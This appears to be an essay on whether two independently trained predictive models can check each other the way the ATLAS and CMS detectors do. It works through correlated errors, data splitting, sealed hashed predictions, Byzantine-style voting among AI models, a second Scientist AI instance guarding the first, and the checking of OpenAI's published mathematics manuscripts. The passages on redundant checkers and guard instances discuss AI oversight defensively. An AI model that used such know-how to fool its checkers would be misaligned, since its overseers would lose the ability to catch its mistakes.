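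As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, which makes their agreement more trustworthy. But Goel and colleagues found that a larger share of the remaining mistakes are common to several models, so a second model is less likely to catch them. It is uncertain whether mistakes have continued to become more similar, because the study covers no models released after early 2025 and Liu tested only a few newer ones.

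Softening pushes the errors of interatomic potentials in the same direction. Without it, they could in principle scatter as widely as wrong answers in mathematics do, because potentials predict numbers. If a barrier is 1.0 eV high and three potentials underestimate it by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 eV, a chemist who compares them will see values from 0.5 to 0.7 eV and may assume that the true height is in that range.

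## What would two predictors need in order to check each other as ATLAS and CMS do?

ATLAS and CMS each record new collisions, but two predictors often learn from the same archive of past results and can learn the same mistakes. Their builders can make them more independent, but usually only by spending more money or accepting less accurate predictions.

### New measurements and a shared archive

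ATLAS and CMS each recorded a peak near 125 GeV, which gave physicists two sets of observations of the same particle. But two models can both predict that a new molecule will bind to a protein without any observations of that molecule, because they extrapolate from earlier experiments on other molecules. If those experiments are misleading, both predictions can be wrong in the same way.

The false excess at 750 GeV disappeared because both detectors kept recording collisions. A trained model, however, doesn't change until someone retrains it, so two models can keep giving the same wrong answer until a laboratory tests the molecule.

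An ideal predictor would make this problem worse. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes one whose answers depend only on its data, the theories it can consider, and its prior, which is the plausibility it assigns to each theory before any data come in. Two perfect predictors with the same data, theories and prior would always give the same answer, whether right or wrong, so their agreement would be no evidence that the answer was right.

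Real models fall short of this ideal, so a second one can be useful even if it learns from the same archive. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a predictor of this kind called Scientist AI, which would explain observations and estimate probabilities without taking actions. They acknowledge that its training might miss a good theory, because no practical search can try every theory. A separately trained model might find the missed theory, but it could not supply observations missing from the archive.

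### One hundred molecules

Suppose two models predict whether each of 100 new molecules binds to a protein, and 25 of them do. Each model is wrong about 20 per cent of the molecules that bind and 20 per cent of those that don't, so it makes 20 mistakes. It predicts that 35 molecules will bind, and 20 of those (57 per cent) actually do.

The table shows what happens when the models' errors are independent and when they have a correlation of 0.75. The second case is plausible, since AlphaFold 3's and Chai-1's errors in placing ligands on Mac1 had a correlation of 0.72.

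| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Both predict binding | 19 molecules, of which 16 bind | 31 molecules, of which 19 bind |
| Both predict no binding | 49 molecules, of which 1 binds | 61 molecules, of which 4 bind |
| The models disagree | 32 molecules, of which 8 bind | 8 molecules, of which 2 bind |
| Both models are wrong | 4 molecules | 16 molecules |

If the two models' errors are independent, 84 per cent of the molecules that both pick will bind. If the errors are correlated, only 61 per cent will, hardly better than the 57 per cent for one model alone.

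Someone who sees only the predictions can't tell which case applies. The correlated models disagree about 8 molecules, but two much better models, each wrong about 4 molecules and with independent errors, would also disagree about roughly 8. Agreement on 92 molecules is therefore compatible with either 80 or 96 per cent accuracy.

Testing the 8 disputed molecules would not settle the matter. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of the two models is wrong about each disputed molecule, however many other mistakes they share. The outsider also needs to know how many mistakes each model makes in total, w₁ and w₂. If d is the number of disagreements,

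molecules that both get wrong = (w₁ + w₂ − d) / 2.

For the correlated models this gives (20 + 20 − 8)/2, or 16. To estimate w₁ and w₂, a laboratory has to test molecules chosen at random, including some on which the models agree.

### Keeping the training data apart

The most direct way to make two models' errors less correlated is to train them on different data. If a field has only one archive, the builders can divide it, preferably by source. For example, they could train one model on protein structures that laboratories measured with X-rays and the other on structures measured with electron microscopes. A random division would help little, because both halves would have the same gaps. Each half of the Materials Project's data, for instance, would still contain few of the high-energy atomic arrangements whose scarcity made three interatomic potentials too soft.

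Each model would then have fewer examples to learn from, but the split can still be worthwhile. Suppose that dividing the data raises each model's error rate from 20 to 25 per cent and reduces the correlation between their errors from 0.75 to 0.25. The number of molecules that both models get wrong would fall from 16 to 11 out of 100. The laboratory would have 28 disputed molecules to test instead of 8.

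Builders who can't divide their data can at least choose very different designs. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of model on the same 2,000 small photographs and compared their mistakes on 500 others. Two networks designed for images made similar mistakes, but their errors were only weakly correlated with those of the other kinds of model. In another test, eight models of the same design predicted house prices, each lacking a different piece of information, such as the age of the houses. Their errors were still moderately to strongly correlated.

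These results may overstate what a different design can achieve. Li and colleagues did not try to make their models accurate, and inaccurate models make many mistakes that other models don't share. Among language models, the more accurate ones make more similar mistakes.

Many scientific predictors learn from simulations, so their builders should also use different simulators. Density functional theory, for example, needs an approximate formula for how electrons affect one another, and there are many such formulas. If two teams use different ones, their potentials are less likely to have the same errors. Lattice physicists get similar protection by using different discretisations. However, the second team then has to repeat a very large calculation instead of downloading the first team's results.

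Neither model should train on the other's predictions, and they shouldn't both train on an earlier model's, as AlphaFold 3 and OpenFold3 did on AlphaFold 2's. This becomes harder as scientists add predictions to public databases. Builders can exclude everything added after the first predictor came out, but then they also lose the new measurements. Database curators could prevent this loss by recording whether each entry came from an experiment or a model.

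### Separate builders and sealed predictions

If different people write the two programs, a mistake in one is less likely to appear in the other. This roughly doubles the labour, and the Knight–Leveson experiment showed that programmers working separately can still make the same mistakes. Choosing teams from different fields might help, because a group that simulates molecules with physics would probably make different assumptions from one that trains language models.

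The teams also have to finalise their predictions before comparing them, for the same reason that ATLAS and CMS analysed their data blind. Each team can publish a hash of its predictions, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if any prediction changes. Once both codes are public, the teams reveal their files, and anyone can check that the files match the codes. If a file contained only one yes-or-no answer, a rival could discover it by calculating the code for each possibility, so the team should add a long random number to the file before calculating its code.

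The teams must also agree on the list of questions before they seal their predictions. Sealing takes almost no effort, so they could otherwise seal thousands of predictions and reveal only those on which they agree.

### Testing the predictors in the laboratory

Once the predictions are fixed, a laboratory can measure how often the two models are wrong together. The number of tests it needs depends on how accurate the models are. In the example, testing all 100 molecules would probably be enough to distinguish 4 shared mistakes from 16. But suppose each model is wrong only 1 per cent of the time. Both will then be wrong about once in 10,000 predictions if their errors are independent, and about 50 times if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. A thousand tests would probably reveal a correlation that strong, but confirming that the errors are nearly independent would take tens of thousands.

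The result applies only to similar cases. A correlation measured on one well-studied protein may be much lower than the correlation on a protein unlike any in the archive, where both models have little relevant data.

When the models disagree, the laboratory should test the disputed prediction. Bengio and colleagues propose, as a general rule, that scientists prefer experiments whose outcomes should most reduce the uncertainty between rival theories. Suppose a scientist trusts two models equally, and one gives a molecule a 90 per cent chance of binding while the other gives it 10 per cent. If the molecule binds, the scientist should put the odds at nine to one in favour of the first model. If both had given it 90 per cent, the test would not help the scientist choose between them.

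But a laboratory that followed this rule alone would seldom discover mistakes the models share, so it should reserve part of its budget for testing predictions on which they agree. If tests are cheap, the laboratory may not need a second model, because it can test all 35 molecules the first one picks. The second model is most useful when each test is slow or expensive.

### Taking a vote

In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) propose having several models check one another automatically. They borrow a method that keeps a network of computers working even when some of them send false messages. To tolerate f faulty models, a system needs at least 3f + 1 models in total. A system of four can therefore tolerate one faulty model, and it accepts an answer when three agree.

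This guarantee fails if two of the four models share an error, and if three share it, the system accepts the wrong answer. To prevent this, deVadoss and Artzt recommend using models with different designs, hardware, training data and suppliers. That should help, but the formula doesn't define how different the models must be, and language models from rival companies still make many of the same mistakes.

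In one of deVadoss and Artzt's examples, five modules in a self-driving car judge an object on the road. Four identify it as a plastic bag and one as a person, so the car drives on. They assume that the majority is right, but if the four modules share a blind spot, the vote overrules the only correct warning. A car has to decide at once, but a chemist can usually run a test when one prediction disagrees with the others.

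Bengio and colleagues propose that before people see a Scientist AI's answer, a second instance of the same system would estimate whether revealing it could cause harm. This would check the answer's consequences rather than its correctness. They also suggest that another instance could guard the first for redundancy. However, they want the system to give the same result whenever it receives the same query, so a second instance with the same training would repeat any mistaken belief about the world.

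They could reply that a Scientist AI has less need of a second predictor, because it would average its predictions over all plausible theories and report uncertainty where those theories conflict. People could also ask it to justify each step of an explanation, much as scientists question one another's work. A separately trained predictor would still protect better against missed theories, since these features would help with theories the system had already found.

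### Checking models that outsiders cannot run

Two operators can compare sealed predictions without giving anyone their models' weights. Outsiders who have their own model can run a weaker check. The method Gorbett and Jana tested needs only the text of the first model's answer, because the second model supplies the probabilities.

But outsiders can look for errors only on the questions that the operators agree to answer. Masters and colleagues themselves ran altered proteins through co-folding models, and found that the models still placed ligands in binding pockets that the alterations had ruined. An operator might never have put such strange proteins on the list of questions.

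Some operators may restrict access because their model is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could use even a model that takes no actions to learn how to build a weapon. A user could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it what happened. A second model with the same abilities would be just as dangerous and would also need protection. If each model has a 2 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 4 per cent.

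A second model that covers only one field would be less dangerous. For it to work as a checker, its builders would have to train it on the field's own measurements. Bengio and colleagues suggest training such narrow models on the outputs of a more powerful one, but a checker made that way could learn the powerful model's mistakes.

The second model would also need an organization able and willing to build it. Several teams rebuilt AlphaFold 3, helped by a public archive and, in OpenFold's case, donated computing. Far fewer organizations can train the largest general models, and a company has little commercial reason to pay for one just to confirm a competitor's results. CERN, by contrast, planned for two general-purpose detectors from the start.

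### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that it had produced with a model nobody outside the company could use. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. OpenAI did not name the model or release the prompts. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent advisory group had urged AI companies to disclose both.

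Mathematicians can check some of these results without a second model. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Anyone can run the check, and the outcome doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof. Two mathematicians have accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas in an earlier proof, which the company denies. If they were right, a match between their solution and OpenAI's would not count as independent confirmation, but this would not affect whether the proof was valid.

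The results without Lean proofs are less secure. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours of their release. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

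A rival model could help by proving the same theorems in a different way or by finding a faulty step, but the models available to outsiders may not be good enough. Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that when the mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, about one of the prominent results, it replied that the result was a serious hallucination. The reply doesn't show whether the proof is wrong or the weaker model failed to follow it.

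A Lean proof also can't confirm OpenAI's account of how it got the results. The company said nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. According to Infobae, he also wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem the model tends to get wrong.

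### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026 all had complete Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) notes that the proofs never use "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step. A complete proof establishes only the statement written in Lean, so people still have to check that this is the statement they care about.

In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof of its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, did not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI said the model may have produced two different proofs.

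The mismatch may be more serious for a result on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics. In late October OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists in a rigorous mathematical sense, but gave the 1,147-page manuscript only to a committee of five physicists. The committee later released the Lean code. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the code proves only a weak kind of existence, which the official statement of the problem explicitly excludes. Within hours of the release, other groups were using AI agents to try to explain the proof from the code.

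The committee published the manuscript after further criticism, saying it had felt responsible for checking such an important claim before distributing it. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on the same blog, objects that OpenAI had already publicized the claim, so for a month the secrecy only kept experts from challenging it. Two operators would face the same objection if they compared their models in private and announced that the models agreed but withheld the predictions.

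The program Lean can check that a mathematical proof follows from its assumptions. Scientists who predict how molecules behave have no equivalent, because whether a molecule binds to a protein depends on facts that may not be in any archive. A second predictor can help them decide which molecules to test, but they still have to run the tests.
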